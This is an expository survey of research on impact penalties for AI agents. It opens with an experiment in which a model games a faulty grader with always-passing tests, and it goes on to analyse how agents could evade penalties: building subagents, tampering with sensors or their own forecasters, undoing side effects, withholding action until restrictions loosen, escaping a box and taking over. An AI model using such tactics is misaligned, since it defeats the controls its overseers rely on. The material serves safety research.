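In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a programming task with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, the model wrote such a test and gave an incorrect solution in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on its instructions. The rate was 54% even when the instructions forbade this. An ordinary KL penalty reduced the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

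Zhao and colleagues then applied the penalty only to responses that the model gave without special instructions, while training it under the instruction to act as a programmer. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2% under all four sets of instructions, and average accuracy was close to that of training without a penalty. Accuracy varied considerably between runs, so small differences in it mean little, but the cheating result is much clearer. It suggests that the situations in which developers compare a model with its reference can matter as much as the weight they give the comparison.

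### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

A model often loses earlier abilities when it learns a new task, so forgetting is one test of whether divergence tracks unintended change. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, in toy models and language models of moderate size, divergence from the original model on the new task determines how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. That correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so divergence is at best a rough guide even to this side effect.

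It is a much poorer guide to what happens outside the model. Suppose the language model that operates the grid also writes a daily report.

| Reference model | Trained model | Divergence per episode (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the report with a certain greeting once in a million episodes | Always uses the greeting | 20 |
| Shuts down the grid once in a million episodes | Always shuts it down | 20 |
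| Shuts down the grid once in a million episodes | Shuts it down in 1% of episodes | 0.12 |
| Opens a critical circuit breaker in 10% of episodes | Always opens it | 3.3 |
| Shuts down the grid in 90% of episodes | Does the same | 0 |
| Shuts down the grid in 90% of episodes | Never shuts it down | 3.3 |

The greeting and the certain shutdown have the same score because the reference model is equally unlikely to produce either. The score does not depend on what the output does to the grid. If the designers included the grid's condition in the state, a penalty on states would come closer to measuring impact. But it would still score states by how rarely the reference policy reaches them, so it would penalise unusually good health in the simulated patients as well as unusually bad health.

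The last two rows of the table show how the penalty can preserve a fault. If developers start with a reference model that harms people, a trained model can continue the harm without penalty and is penalised if it stops. Comparing the agent with a world in which it is off would count the shutdowns as part of its impact. Developers who use a reference policy as the baseline have to find and correct such faults before training begins, including those that appear only in situations they have not yet seen.

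## Can an agent score low while changing a great deal?

An agent that maximises U = u − μR benefits from anything that lowers R, and having a small effect is only one way to lower it. The agent could also destroy the evidence of what it did, undo some of the consequences, leave the work to another machine, or change how it calculates R. Readers of Armstrong's posts raised several of these problems, and Armstrong found others.

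### Cancelling side effects

In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent with a coarse-grained penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale. Anything the agent did would disturb the world slightly, and the disturbance would grow. To keep its score low, the agent would have to force events back to the course they would have taken without it. He therefore thought a huge penalty covering the whole world would lead an agent to exert a great deal of power.

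Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped with the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this objection failed. Because u is bounded, the agent will never accept a penalty larger than the most it can gain. If u lies between 0 and 1, designers therefore need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan a penalty smaller than its u. Christiano's example was an AI in a sealed box, with a measure that covers only the world outside the box for the next hour. Someone sterilises the box and looks at the answer when the hour is over.

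Yudkowsky replied with the example of a sneeze that prevents a hurricane. In his story, the AI realises that its answer will save Florida, so it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Suppose giving the answer is worth u = 1, μ is 2, and R is the largest gap between the two forecasts for any one variable.

| Plan | u | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
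| Answer, and let the sneeze save Florida | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Answer, then imitate the hurricane badly | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Answer, then imitate the hurricane well | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The limit on u stops the agent from accepting a large penalty, but a good imitation incurs only a small penalty. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the breakout itself changes the forecasts. It probably would, because destroying a state takes a lot of machinery, and a long and varied list of variables ought to include at least one that the machinery would affect.

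Christiano also doubted that the agent could foresee the hurricane at all. He suggested a model in which a million events each switch the hurricane between happening and not happening, so that it happens only if an odd number of the events occur. The sneeze is one of them. If pᵢ is the agent's probability for each of the others, and they are independent, the sneeze changes the forecast by

gap = |1 − 2p₁| × |1 − 2p₂| × … × |1 − 2pₙ|

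If the agent is 99% sure about each of 1,000 other events, the gap is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than two in a billion. If even one of the events is as random as a coin flip, the gap is zero. The sneeze may still decide whether Florida survives, but an agent that can't predict which way has no predicted effect to cancel.

This answer works for the weather, but not for all consequences. Another reader imagined asking an AI whether a certain computer program ever stops running. The answer would prove a theorem that physicists would use to develop a new source of energy. An AI that knew enough about people and economics could predict much of this without tracking air molecules. In Yudkowsky's own version, an answer leads a researcher to break up with their partner, and the AI then goes to enormous lengths to reunite them.

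Christiano pointed out that his example ignored everything after the first hour, including whatever people did with the answer. Yudkowsky then asked what the impact measure added. He argued that an AI would be just as safe without it if the AI cared only about the next hour, gave a short answer and was destroyed afterward. Christiano said that the measure would also deter the AI from breaking out during the hour to seize its reward. He had meant only to show that butterfly effects did not make an impact measure unworkable, and he doubted that anyone could define a more general measure that left an agent useful.

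Armstrong suggested penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that an agent that seized control and later undid the effects would still be penalised. This discourages large cancellations but leaves an incentive for small ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, an intact vase counts as a side effect, so the agent can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

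Some cancelling is useful, though. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, removes the incentive to put the first vase back. But the agent then receives the penalty for the second vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty.

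Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the do-nothing baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh new side effects. They add that many tasks have no clear finishing point and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They would rather let the agent undo the steps it took towards the goal but not the consequences of reaching it. This requires a causal graph that separates the two, and they consider the problem unsolved.

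### When every action has the maximum penalty

In the earlier hurricane example, an agent that directly estimates the gap between the two worlds gives almost any action an R of 1.998 out of 2, so making a cup of tea scores the same as steering the storm into the largest city.

The penalty is now saturated, so no value of μ rules out the storm but still allows the tea. If μ is 0.4, both actions have a penalty of about 0.8, and the agent will take whichever gives the higher u. If μ is 0.6, both penalties are about 1.2, and an agent whose u cannot exceed 1 will do nothing.

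Armstrong's rule of estimating both forecasts before subtracting solves this example, because the tea then scores zero while steering the storm still scores 1.998. Lindner and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, using probabilities averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had turned the idea into a working penalty.

The rule depends on what remains predictable in a chaotic system. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of such a system's motion may be predictable even when nobody can say exactly what it will do. An agent that cannot tell where the next storm will land might still know that its factories will double the number of storms in a decade. The list of variables should therefore include long-run totals as well as individual events.

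Saturation can return as the agent's predictions improve. Lindner and colleagues think this matters most when the world is sensitive to actions that almost every task requires, such as moving around. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have large effects, penalizing them heavily does little harm to ordinary work. They also warn that an advanced agent may change how it represents the world to predict it better, and the designers would then lose control over which details count.

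An agent could also try to make the world less chaotic. Suppose it is penalized for disturbing the weather every time it acts. If it quietly built a system to control the weather, its later actions would no longer disturb it, and the agent would avoid those penalties. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, since the agent would take control of the weather in order to have less effect on it.

### Variables that nobody listed

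An agent can change a great deal and still incur little penalty if the penalty is based on a list of variables and the agent keeps those variables steady. Armstrong acknowledged in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing any country's GDP or the number of people looking at funny pictures of cats. He thought it more plausible that the AI would interfere with its source for those figures. If the list contains a power sensor's reading instead of the power supply itself, an agent that controls the sensor can cut the power without changing the reading.

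Armstrong's answer was to use a longer and more varied list of variables, but the score also depends on how the variables are combined. If the agent is certain to change one variable out of a million, an average over the variables is a millionth of its maximum, while the sum of the gaps over complete cells is still 2, the highest possible score.

The upper limit of 1 on u also helps. Suppose a paperclip maker can expect u = 0.99 by ordinary means. Taking over the world could add at most 0.01, so even a small extra penalty would make the takeover a bad choice. The agent would have to find a takeover plan that hardly disturbed any of the variables, and it would gain little by finding one.

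One commenter was unconvinced, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that software can be designed to be so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. A list of a million variables is the complicated kind. The commenter guessed that an opponent somewhat cleverer than the designers would find a loophole in about 1% of attempts. If so, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding at least one loophole in 100 attempts would be 63%. An agent that tests plans against its own model of the world can make far more attempts than that before anybody sees it act.

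An accurate measurement of the wrong quantity can still lead to harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and another produces a smaller mass of mostly toxic waste. The AI chooses the second because its waste weighs less. Changing μ doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if μ is high and keeps using the toxic reaction if μ is low. Adding toxicity to the list would help, but the designers would have to know which chemicals harm people.

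### Other systems that would have done the same

The earlier case of two AIs that share a task shows how a backup can hide an agent's impact. Suppose the first AI is certain to black out the country if it comes on, and a second AI has a 99% chance of causing the blackout if the first fails to come on. The chance of a blackout is then 100% with the first AI on and about 99% with it off, so its gap is 0.01, the same as for the agent that raises the yearly risk from 1% to 2%. Compared with a world that has neither AI, the gap is 0.99.

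The same problem arises if people respond to a failed signal by turning on a replacement, even after a delay. If the replacement would come on three months later, both machines could plan a disaster for the fourth month, and the future would look much the same whichever machine came on.

The designers could instead plan to use a different kind of AI as the replacement. If it is safe and equally useful, they hardly need the low-impact agent. If it is dangerous, its damage becomes part of the baseline, and the low-impact agent can do the same damage without a penalty.

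Armstrong and Levinstein propose fixing this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. The first AI in the blackout example would then calculate its impact as if the second were off, and its gap would rise to 0.99. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one problem and say they would much rather have a proof that no further problems exist. A design may still be unsafe after people have patched every problem they can think of.

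Indifference also doesn't stop many small effects from adding up. Suppose that 100 agents each have a separate 1% chance of causing a blackout this year, and that nothing else can cause one. The chance of a blackout is then 63%. An agent that takes the other 99 into account calculates a gap of only 0.0037, because a blackout is likely even without it. If it assumes that the others are off, the gap rises to 0.01. With a μ of 10, the penalty is then 0.1, which each agent would accept for a task worth 1.

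### Passing the work to a successor

An agent might build a subagent to have the impact for it. This gains the agent little if R compares the future given X with the future given not-X. If the subagent blacks out the country, a blackout is more likely given X than given not-X, and the agent gets the same penalty as if it had cut the power itself. The exception is a subagent whose effects happen too far away or too late to count toward the penalty.

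Subagents are a much greater problem for measures of what an agent could do, such as attainable utility preservation. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* demonstrates this in a small grid world. A robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how well it could achieve another goal, reaching a red button, if it tried. If each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the red button by 10%, a robot eight squares away could get 0.43 and a robot one square away 0.9.

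The parts of a second robot lie nearby. The first robot assembles everything except the legs. It programs the second robot to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's goal. It attaches the legs last. At each stage, the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it receives no penalty.

After that, the first robot does nothing, and the second can take any action. With a stepwise baseline, the first robot's penalty is then always zero, because the baseline is also to do nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this is true even if the measure depends only on the state of the world.

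Simulating several steps ahead doesn't always help either. The first robot can program the second to protect the first robot's ability to reach the red button while the first robot behaves as the simulation assumes, and to do anything at all once it behaves differently. This fails if the simulation assumes that the first robot does nothing, because the first robot really does nothing too. The second robot then can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to keep to the restrictions.

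A baseline in which the first robot does nothing from the start is harder to defeat. The second robot can take a short cut that the first must avoid because it passes too close to the red button. But the second robot can't press the button, because if it were about to, the first robot could achieve the red-button goal just by waiting, and the first robot's penalty would rise. The penalty no longer prevents the pair from gaining the power to press the button, but it still stops them from pressing it.

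The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, it could get the red button pressed within a turn, and that ability would count towards its penalty. The opposite is true for a penalty on losing power, where an obedient second robot helps the first keep its abilities.

| What the penalty depends on | Baseline: doing nothing at the latest step | Baseline: doing nothing from the start |
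|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | A subagent can remove it | A subagent makes no difference |
| The agent becoming less able | A subagent can remove it | It still applies |
| The agent becoming more able | A subagent can remove it | A subagent can avoid most of it |

Adding the second robot's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder could do the same job if the first robot set it rolling towards the blue button. A boulder has no choices, so it makes little sense to ask how well it could reach the red button if it tried. But a robot with fixed programming can't go to the red button either, and it is hard to say how it differs from the boulder.

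An agent can even lower its score without a second machine. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong describes a robot that can reach its goal in 8 steps by passing three squares from a red button, or in 46 steps by a route that never comes closer than seven. If the robot can disable its ability to go south for a while, it can take the short route without a further penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the button. Reaching the button was never part of its goal, and it disables the ability only to lower its score.

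Turner replied that this was a key problem in measuring impact, and that solving it would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. He added that such restrictions can be good, because an agent might limit itself to gaining power for one narrow purpose instead of in general. This depends on whether the restriction is real. A robot is safer around the red button if it has disabled its southward motor, but not if it has put an unrestricted machine in charge.

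### Changing the forecaster

An ordinary utility function scores each possible world regardless of what anyone believes about it. R instead compares two forecasts that the agent itself makes, so the agent might be able to lower R by altering its prediction module.

Suppose an agent considers a plan to change its module so that the module always outputs a 1% chance of a blackout, and then to black out the country. If the agent judges this plan with its present module, the gap is 0.99 and it rejects the plan. But if the designers defined R as whatever number a particular piece of hardware produces, the plan makes that number zero, and the agent has a reason to carry it out.

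Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want an abstract definition of the module that doesn't refer to a physical box the agent could tamper with. They warn that it may be hard to tell which definition an agent is really using, especially if it also estimates probabilities elsewhere in its program. An agent could also leave the module untouched and still get a lower R by using the code that prepares the module's inputs to filter out every report of damage.

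Even an honest agent can disagree with its later self about how much it matters. Suppose the agent knows how apricots and biscuits affect the capricious voter in the tied election, and will toss a coin to choose the voter's breakfast. Before the toss, Alice's chance of winning is 50% with the agent on and 50% with it off, so R is zero. After the toss, the agent knows whether Alice will win if it stays on, so her chance is either 0% or 100% with the agent on and still 50% with it off, a gap of one half.

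With an ordinary utility function, the expected score before the toss would be the average of the scores after it. Here the penalty is zero before the toss but averages one half after it. The agent may approve of its plan and then want to abandon it when it sees the coin. It could prevent this by building a machine that tosses the coin out of sight and serves the breakfast. Investors who balance average returns against risk can face a similar conflict between their plans and later preferences.

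Armstrong and Levinstein expect an agent to try to change any goal that isn't a utility function, if it can, but they don't know what such goals would turn into. Designers could make the agent calculate R just once, when it chooses its whole plan, but they would then have to stop it from revising the plan. They would also be relying on forecasts the agent made before it learned anything from acting.

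### Small chances of enormous harm

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth this year, and otherwise changes nothing. The forecasts with the agent on and off overlap by 99.9%, so the gap is 0.001. The agent that raises the risk of a blackout from 1% to 2% has a gap ten times as large. If u cannot exceed 1, a penalty on the gap is certain to deter the more dangerous agent only if μ is above 1,000. At that weight, the penalty would also rule out anything else that changed a forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points.

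Other measures give more weight to rarer events, but they don't account for how bad an event is. The table assumes that extinction has a one-in-a-billion chance without the agent, and that a blackout kills ten people.

| Effect of the agent | Largest gap | KL divergence (bits) | χ² | Rise in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout risk rises from 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
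| Extinction risk rises from one in a billion to 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.018 | 1,000 | About 8 million |
| Chance that a village lamp turns green rises from one in a billion to 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.018 | 1,000 | 0 |

The χ² divergence penalizes the extinction risk heavily, but it penalizes the green lamp equally. If either event were impossible without the agent, the KL and χ² divergences would both be infinite, even if the agent gave the event only a one-in-a-trillion chance. Only the count of deaths distinguishes extinction from the lamp, because someone decided that deaths matter.

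A penalty on expected deaths has the opposite fault if it has no upper limit. Suppose the agent thinks of a far-fetched scenario with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of preventing 10³⁰ future lives, and the penalty counts these as deaths. The expected loss is 10 billion, more than 1,000 times the expected loss from the 0.1% extinction risk if the latter counts only people alive today. If the agent had to choose between the two, it would accept the extinction risk. If even doing nothing left some chance of the far-fetched disaster, the agent might spend all its effort reducing that chance.

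To avoid this, the probability of a disaster has to fall faster than its penalty grows. Designers can't easily check in advance whether it does, because a more intelligent agent will think of stranger disasters. They could cap the penalty instead, but the agent would then treat every disaster beyond the cap as equally bad.

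## Can an agent under such a penalty still do useful work?

A useful result changes what people can expect, so the penalty counts an agent's successes as well as its damage. If an agent lowers the yearly chance of a blackout from 2% to 1%, the gap between the two forecasts is 0.01, the same as for the agent that raises the chance from 1% to 2%. In *Reduced impact AI*, a correct answer about where to aim the laser decides whether Earth stays habitable, and no measure of this kind could treat that effect as small.

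Even a modest success can have large effects once people hear about it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could influence later AI research, economic policy and philosophy. The agent can still do some work that is small enough to go unnoticed. For example, if many paperclips already move in and out of its room and nobody counts them carefully, the agent can add a few more without leaving a detectable trace. Anything more ambitious needs a weaker penalty or an exemption from it.

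### Lowering the weight

The simplest approach is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it in steps until u rises. If doing nothing gives u = 0 and R = 0, the agent prefers a useful plan to doing nothing once μ is below u/R for that plan. It prefers a takeover to the useful plan once μ is below

(u_takeover − u_useful) / (R_takeover − R_useful)

The safe range lies between these two values. It exists only if the useful plan gives more u per unit of R than the takeover does. In the table, the useful plan has u = 0.9, while the takeover has u = 1 and R = 2, the largest possible sum of the gaps.

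| R of the useful plan | Values of μ at which the agent does the useful work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 9 |
| 1.7 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| 1.79 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| 1.9 | None |

In the third row, designers who started at μ = 100 and halved it each time would go from 0.78, where the agent does nothing, to 0.39, where it takes over. In the last row, taking smaller steps wouldn't help. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower μ a million times without any effect, and that the next step might take the agent straight to dangerous behaviour. The useful plan could get a high R without being harmful, since news coverage of its success could be enough.

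Alexander Turner later worked out what designers would need to know to lower the weight μ safely. He assumed that u lies between 0 and 1 and that the impact measure R scores catastrophes much higher than reasonable plans. Suppose reasonable plans have an R of at most 1 and a u between 0.4 and 0.7, and every catastrophe has an R of at least 10. Once μ falls to 0.3, the best reasonable plan beats any plan with a u below 0.4, because its u is at least 0.3 higher and its penalty is at most 0.3. A catastrophe can't beat doing nothing until μ is below 0.1. The safe range spans at least a factor of three, so designers who divide μ by less than three at each step can't skip it. To be chosen, a catastrophe must also beat the reasonable plans, which widens the range to a factor of 4.5.

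The designers can use this to decide how large their steps can be, but not where to start. Turner suggests using a small unit of impact, such as the impact of making one paperclip. The designers could then start with μ so high that even the maximum u would not justify more than one unit of impact. Turner also prefers subtracting a penalty to putting a fixed cap on R, because under a cap the agent takes the highest-scoring plan that fits, even if the last small gain in u requires much more impact.

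Turner's argument depends on a measure that separates catastrophes from reasonable plans. If R cannot exceed 2, a tenfold separation requires every reasonable plan to score 0.2 or less. That rules out the last three rows of the table.

The agent might also exploit the way the designers choose μ. If they lower μ whenever the agent does nothing, the agent could keep refusing to act until a later version had a μ low enough to leave it almost unrestricted. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player can reject a poor offer. Refusing helps the agent only if its u counts what later versions achieve, as "paperclips in the world" would. Armstrong thought his proposed methods for stopping separate agents from cooperating could prevent this.

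Another approach is to lower the penalty's weight as the AI learns. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes an AI that starts by learning what people want and helping in low-impact ways, with the penalty disappearing as it gathers evidence about the right utility function. If poor evidence made the AI confident in the wrong utility function, the penalty would disappear while people still needed it.

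### Exempting the message

Designers usually know more about the benefit they want than about all the harms they want to prevent. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest leaving the agent's message, O, out of the penalty. They compare P(W | X, O) with P(W | not-X, O), so the agent pays only for differences that remain once an observer has read the message. In terms of mutual information, the penalty becomes

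I(X;W|O) = H(X|O) − H(X|W,O)

This is how much someone who already had the message would learn about activation from the future. If W includes the message, the full mutual information is I(X;O) + I(X;W|O), and the exemption removes the first term.

However, mutual information works badly here because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about activation that remains after reading the message. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of coming on, and the message is a 20-bit set of coordinates for the laser. If the agent is off, the message is random, with about a million possibilities. The correct coordinates are therefore about a million times as likely if the agent is on, and an observer who sees them has only 0.00002 bits of uncertainty left. Conquering the planet would then add at most 0.00002 bits to the agent's score. Comparing the two forecasts directly avoids this problem, as it did for an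 agent that was almost certain to come on.

The exemption leaves the message unconstrained. One reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the agent could aim the laser so that a smaller piece of the comet hit a particular city. Armstrong replied that this would not help an agent whose goal was to save all humans. The reader answered that some people can argue lucidly that destroying a particular city would benefit humanity as a whole. Armstrong accepted that the output channel was dangerous, and claimed only that it would be the one unsafe part of the system. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting the message to coordinates, or by applying a reduced penalty to effects that come through it.

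Another reader asked why the designers didn't just put the agent in a box with one output wire. One answer was that even a computer with no network connection affects its surroundings through sound and electromagnetic waves. Another was that a more capable agent would be better at escaping from a box, but also better at keeping its impact low if that was its goal.

The random noise causes a further problem, because it has only about a 1 in 10²⁴¹ chance of typing a particular 100-byte message. A reader argued that even if the designers specify that noise produced the message, the agent would find almost any other explanation more likely, such as aliens controlling the gas or the world being a simulation. It would then try to have a low impact in that imagined world, which might allow a great deal of damage in the real one. The reader suggested asking for one bit at a time, since noise gets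 a single bit right half the time.

### Making a lucky outcome likely

Designers could also replace the noise with something that writes sensible messages. *The AI, the best human advisor* puts a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain, in the box with the AI. If the AI doesn't come on, the emulation sends advice instead, so a coherent message is no longer evidence that the AI is on. But an AI with a strong penalty will only imitate the emulation as closely as it can.

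To get something better than an imitation, the designers make the comparison conditional on success. In the example, the users want investment advice that earns them ten million dollars within a year. The emulation runs for three subjective weeks and has a 0.1% chance of giving advice that good. The penalty compares a world in which the AI's advice earned them the money with one in which the emulation's advice did. The AI can give excellent advice without a penalty if the emulation could plausibly have given it.

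Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, realised that the emulation was unnecessary. A chatbot could supply short pieces of advice, and for some questions a random choice is enough. Suppose the question is which of 1,000 stocks will rise most over the coming year. If the AI is off, an algorithm picks one at random. A year later, if the recommended stock has beaten all the others, the users announce the fact. Call this announcement A:

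P(A | not-X) = 1/1000

If the AI always picks the winner, P(A | X) = 1. The announcement is then 1,000 times as likely if the AI is on than if it is off, which is about 10 bits of evidence. Without the exemption, the AI would be penalised for a gap of 0.999. Once the penalty is conditional on A, both forecasts are conditional on the users having received the name of the best stock, so the AI is not penalised for being right. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because it makes likely an outcome that people might have reached by luck.

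The announcement would be a dangerous goal because the AI could fake it, but it is safer as a condition. In the world without the AI, people announce success only when they have succeeded, so a faked announcement would make the two forecasts differ.

The AI needs all 10 bits to find the winner, so it has none left for any other purpose. It would have some left if the announcement were less specific. Suppose the users announce success whenever their stock rises tenfold, and eight of the 1,000 stocks will do so. Finding one of the eight takes 7 bits, and the AI could use the other 3 to choose the one that best served some other purpose. The penalty discourages this if it covers the consequences of the choice. A successful random pick would be equally likely to be any of the eight, so an AI that always chose the same one would be distinguishable from chance.

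The penalty doesn't discourage harm that normally accompanies the lucky outcome. Suppose a market crash has a 1% chance in an ordinary year. Random advice sometimes includes betting on falling prices, so it makes the users rich in 9% of crash years but in only 0.01% of other years. Their overall chance of getting rich is about 1 in 1,000, and 90% of the years in which they get rich are crash years. An AI that made a crash 90% likely would match the baseline and incur no penalty for it.

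There is a limit to how far this can go. For any disaster D,

P(D | A, not-X) ≤ P(D | not-X) / P(A | not-X)

Conditioning on a 1-in-1,000 success can therefore make a disaster at most 1,000 times as likely in the baseline. A one-in-a-billion disaster would still have at most a one-in-a-million chance, but a one-in-a-thousand disaster could become certain. *The AI, the best human advisor* suggests using only events with a probability above about 1 in 10,000, because odd things start to happen at lower probabilities. A commenter noted that if designers allow rarer successes, the advice can be better, but there is a greater risk that it will also bring a market crash or a civil war.

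Paul Christiano proposed a simpler way to test for side effects in a comment under Armstrong's post. The designers would use the AI's output normally 96% of the time and reserve four cases, each with a 1% chance, for comparison:

- They don't run the AI.
- They run the AI and shred its output.
- The AI and a person both write an answer, and an evaluator sees the AI's answer before the designers shred both.
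- The same thing happens, but the evaluator sees the person's answer.

The AI would receive one penalty if a hypothetical observer could distinguish the first two cases, and another if the evaluator could distinguish the last two. The first penalty would discourage side effects from running the AI, and the second would make it write like a person. This version would not require anyone to stay in a box or restrict answers to a fixed list. But because the AI would be imitating an ordinary human answer, this version loses the extra help that comes from selecting a lucky one. Christiano was not optimistic about using either version to prevent side effects.

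### Two agents and an asteroid

Deflecting an asteroid is a large effect however designers measure it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing the job between two agents, one supplying the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each agent cares only about worlds in which the other is off, even if it is nearly certain that the other is on.

Suppose a random guess gets each coordinate right one time in 1,000. With both agents off, the laser hits the asteroid one time in a million. If the horizontal agent supplies the correct number while the vertical agent is off, the chance rises to one in 1,000. The horizontal agent therefore calculates a gap of about 0.001 and is willing to answer. The vertical agent reasons the same way. Both agents are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid and saves the planet.

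The scheme doesn't require deceiving the agents, because each can know the other is on and still not care about that case. Either agent would still incur a penalty for escaping and taking over the world, since that would have a large impact even with the other off.

Armstrong and Levinstein note that the scheme fails if the agents are robots that can walk around and meet each other. Each robot would have to act as if the other were switched off while watching it move. Each would need a strange explanation for what it saw, and nobody could predict its behaviour.

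An agent that assumes the other agent is off must also assume that the asteroid will probably hit. One reader of Armstrong's original proposal realised that this would make any harm after the collision seem unimportant. For example, the horizontal agent could pay for more computers with a fraudulent investment scheme, as long as none of its victims planned to withdraw their money before the asteroid arrived. After the laser saved the planet, the victims would discover that their savings were gone.

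Armstrong himself found a more general flaw. Instead of giving a coordinate itself, an agent could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the other agent is off and does something else if it is on. The robot is harmless in every world the agent cares about, so the agent has no reason to avoid building it. But in the real world the other agent is on, so the robot could do anything.

A rule against this is hard to write. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept that means "nothing happens" if the other agent is off and "a nuclear war starts" if it is on. People can see that such a concept is artificial, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how difficult it is to say why. His word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue"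 and "all emeralds are green" equally well.

Armstrong's attempted repair adds another hypothetical observer, a superintelligence that would examine everything the agent produced, including the robot's program. The agent would receive an additional penalty if the superintelligence could tell that it had treated the case where the other agent is off as special. A robot whose program checked for the other agent would reveal this. If the program didn't depend on the other agent at all, the robot would have to behave as safely with that agent on as with it off. Armstrong said that the idea still had flaws. The program could, for instance, respond to something that only happens when the other agent is on, so the observer would have to recognise indirect clues as well.

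The two-agent scheme is safest when the answer is short, because a bare coordinate leaves little room for a hidden robot. But designers may not need the scheme here. In a comment under *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, a post by Armstrong (2017), Vanessa Kosoy argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe system that only solves mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics, asking for the "correct" coordinate could be dangerous, because the number might affect the world in an unintended way. The scheme is therefore most useful when people can't state the problem formally but can still be sure what a correct answer will do. The asteroid problem doesn't clearly fit that description, although Armstrong meant his laser examples only to illustrate a developing idea.

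### Which consequences should be free?

All these exemptions leave designers to decide which results of success the agent may cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an AI that cures cancer. Patients will notice that they are well, hospitals will lose income, and the population will rise. These are large changes, but people who ask for a cure expect them. They don't want the AI to hide the cure from patients or kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. But if the cure is a self-copying machine that spreads through the biosphere, the AI should be penalized for the spread.

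Exempting everything that follows from the cure would exempt the spread too. Mutual information with activation can't distinguish the two cases either, because any cure that proved the AI had been activated would already raise the mutual information to its maximum.

One possible rule would allow consequences that follow from most ways of completing the task. Almost any cure for cancer would make patients notice that they were well, but few cures would spread by themselves. This resembles conditioning on the announcement in the stock example, with "somebody has cured cancer" as the condition.

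In Yudkowsky's objection, an AI has to shut down a nuclear power station. If most ways of shutting it down release some radiation, the rule would treat a typical release as normal and a clean shutdown as unusual, even though people would want the AI to release as little as possible. The designers could penalise only releases that were larger than usual, but they would first have to decide that radiation was bad. A similar rule for the number of patients cured would have to penalise only numbers that were smaller than usual.

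This is an instance of Shah's point that a measure can hardly be safe, useful and value-agnostic at once. One contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* thought Turner's attainable utility preservation aimed only to prevent catastrophes, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary goals such as inventing a better product. They would have to save it for work that reduced the risk of human extinction, where smaller side effects might be worth accepting. A commenter on *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* accepted, with some qualifications, that low-impact AI cannot yet do really ambitious things, but argued that studying impact was still valuable for understanding power.

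For a single task, designers may not need a general rule, because they could list the few large consequences they want, such as healthier patients and a larger population, and penalise everything else. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI use the measure to list every large effect of its plan, in order of size, so that its operators could decide which ones to allow before it acts. The measure would then only have to be accurate enough that no large effect was missing from the list. The AI would still benefit from having its effects approved, so it might try to influence the operators' decisions.
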